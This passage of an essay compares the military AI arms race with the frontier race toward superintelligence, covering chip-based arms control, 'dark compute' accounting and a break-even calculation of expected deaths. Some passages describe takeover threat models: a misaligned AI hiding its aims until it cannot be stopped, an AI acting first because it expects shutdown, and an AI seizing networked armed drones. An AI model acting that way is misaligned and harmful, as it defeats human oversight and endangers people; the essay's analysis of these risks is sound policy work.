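Both races could give years of warning and then very little. Budgets and factories reveal an arms build-up long before a crisis in which commanders have minutes to decide. So far, developers have also released new AI models publicly. But if AI began to do most of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up sharply, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the superpowers had many years to develop the habits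 that kept the Cold War stable. A misaligned system would also have a reason to hide its aims until people could no longer stop it.

The frontier race is easier to limit at present because it needs many advanced chips, and their supply depends on a few companies, including Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Brundage proposes that companies and countries account for how they use most of their computing power, so that inspectors could look for "dark compute", the part that nobody has accounted for.

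Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in the same collection. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look nearly identical and thorough inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies, rather than a treaty, to make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. Their objection is very strong for drones but weaker for a cap on the largest training runs, which could apply to every developer without inspectors having to tell military projects from civilian ones. Thorough inspections would still expose secrets, however. As Rendall and colleagues point out, such a cap would also lose its effect over time, because better methods will eventually let people build very capable AI on ordinary equipment.

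Rivals also have more reason to help each other in the frontier race, since no government would benefit if another country lost control of a superintelligence. An army has much less reason to help its enemy build more reliable drones. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think governments could similarly share alignment methods, even without a treaty.

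### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how these differences affect the adoption strategy. Suppose fielding more military AI adds a 1% chance of a war that kills 10 million people, while the frontier race carries a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. That is an average of 100,000 deaths from the added risk of war and 80 million from the frontier race. The strategy saves lives on average if it cuts the frontier risk by more than 0.125% of its original size (100,000 divided by 80 million), which means lowering the chance of extinction from 1% to below 0.99875%.

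If the added war is nuclear and would kill 2 billion people, the expected death toll is 20 million. To prevent more deaths than it causes, the strategy then has to cut the frontier risk by more than 25%, from 1% to below 0.75%. If it doesn't cut the frontier risk, even a small added war makes it a net harm.

| Added war | Chance that the frontier race kills everyone | Cut needed in that chance |
|---|---|---|
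| 1% chance, 10 million deaths | 1% | 0.125% |
| 1% chance, but one such war in 20 turns nuclear | 1% | 1.4% |
| 1% chance, 2 billion deaths | 10% | 2.5% |
| 1% chance, 2 billion deaths | 1% | 25% |
| 1% chance, 2 billion deaths | 0.1% | 250%, which is impossible |

The size of a conventional war hardly affects the answer. Even one that killed 50 million people would raise the required cut to only about 0.6%. The chance of nuclear war matters far more. In the second row, only one war in 20 turns nuclear, but those wars account for over 90% of the average deaths from fielding.

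The assumed danger of the frontier race matters just as much. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1%, the strategy can't do more good than harm when the frontier risk is below 0.25%, because even removing that risk entirely would save too few lives. No available evidence can distinguish a frontier risk of 0.1% from one of 1% or 10%, so two careful people could use the same method and reach opposite conclusions.

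The remaining input is how much the strategy reduces the frontier risk. The reduction is probably small if the strategy's financial effects range from slowing the frontier race by six weeks to speeding it up by about two months. Suppose each month of delay lowered the frontier risk by 1% of its value, because researchers had longer to work on safety. A six-week delay would then lower it by about 1.4%, which is more than enough to offset the conventional war and about enough to offset the war in the second row, but far below 25%. If the strategy instead sped up the race by eight weeks, the frontier risk would rise by nearly 2%, and the strategy would lead to more deaths in both races.

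Anyone who fears losing the frontier race would also count the harm of a rival winning it. If the adoption strategy makes it five percentage points more likely that a rival gains lasting dominance, and that would be as bad as 100 million deaths, the added harm is equivalent to 5 million deaths. This raises the required cut in the first row from 0.125% to 6.4%. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as 4 billion deaths, the added harm is equivalent to 200 million deaths, and the strategy would do more harm than good even if it removed the whole frontier risk. Horowitz and Kahn, who are sceptical of lasting dominance, would reject the assumed five-point increase.

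The calculation also counts only people alive today. Extinction would prevent later generations from being born, while the survivors of a nuclear war could have children. Counting 92 billion future people as well would raise the number of lives threatened by the frontier race from 8 billion to 100 billion, and lower the cut needed to offset a nuclear war from 25% to 2%. Philosophers disagree about whether to count people who might never exist.

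### How the races affect each other

So far the calculation has treated the two races as separate and left out the harm that autonomous weapons already do. If the added fielding caused drones that choose their own targets to kill 1,000 more people a year, 10,000 more would die in a decade. Including those deaths raises the required cut in the first row from 0.125% to only about 0.14%. But some people will think it wrong to accept near-certain deaths in return for a slightly lower chance of disaster. The average number of deaths also leaves out other harms, such as the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an attack that no person chose.

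Either race could also lead to nuclear war. Autonomous weapons could cause one by threatening a country's nuclear forces or by starting a conflict that escalates. In the frontier race, a government might attack its rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it would. Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, destroying a rival's AI programme might be impossible, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were clearly improving very fast, and that the race could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous because so many advanced chips are made there.

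It may not matter much whether such fears are accurate. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so a government might attack because it wrongly expected its rival to disarm it. He advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces.

If the strategy calmed the frontier race, it would therefore reduce one risk of nuclear war while adding to another. Suppose the frontier race carries a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, on top of its 1% chance of extinction. Its expected death toll is then 100 million instead of 80 million. If the strategy reduces both frontier risks by the same proportion, a 20% cut is enough to offset a 1% chance of an equally deadly war caused by fielding, down from 25%.

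A more important correction is to count only the war risk that the strategy adds to what would exist without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a race to AGI could include an arms race in autonomous weapons, since more capable general AI would speed up weapons research. If a frontier race would bring four-fifths of the added war risk anyway, choosing adoption adds only a 0.2% chance of war, not 1%. The cut needed to offset a nuclear war then falls from 25% to 5%.

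Other interactions work against the strategy. Smaller wars could make a loss of control more likely, which Kempkey and colleagues call the most speculative of their hypotheses. A country at war might deploy AI before making sure it was aligned, because waiting could mean losing. A government short of staff might give AI more secret information and more authority to act without approval. Fighting would also make failures harder to deal with. Outsiders might not learn of a failure, be able to tell whether the AI had caused it, or have a safe way to reach the machines and shut them down.

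They also give counterarguments. Commanders may want predictable systems most when the stakes are high, AI could support officials instead of replacing them, and satellites and AI monitoring could make war zones easier to observe. All of these routes also require AI far more capable than software that recognises a tank. A drone with a $100 computer will not run AI that can plot against people. The more plausible dangers are that armed forces give frontier models authority in their headquarters, or that a frontier model takes over weapons it was never meant to control.

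The second possibility depends on how the weapons connect to each other. If an army can send new software to all its drones overnight, an AI that broke into its network might be able to do the same. That would give it physical force, which software otherwise lacks. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down, so each has a reason to act first. Both reasons would be stronger if the AI could seize thousands of armed drones. A superintelligence might not need them, because it could perhaps design a pathogen or persuade people to do what it wanted. The weapons therefore matter most for AI that is dangerous but not overwhelmingly capable.

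Even a modest effect of this kind could outweigh a conventional war in the calculation. If fielded weapons made the frontier race 10% more likely to kill everyone, raising the chance from 1% to 1.1%, the strategy would have to cut the frontier risk by about 9% to break even in the first row, instead of 0.125%. The design of military drones could therefore matter more than their number. A fleet that runs narrow software and accepts updates only from a technician with a cable would add much less to this risk than one that a frontier model directs over a single network. But the narrow fleet would be slower to update in a war, so armies under competitive pressure may prefer the networked one.
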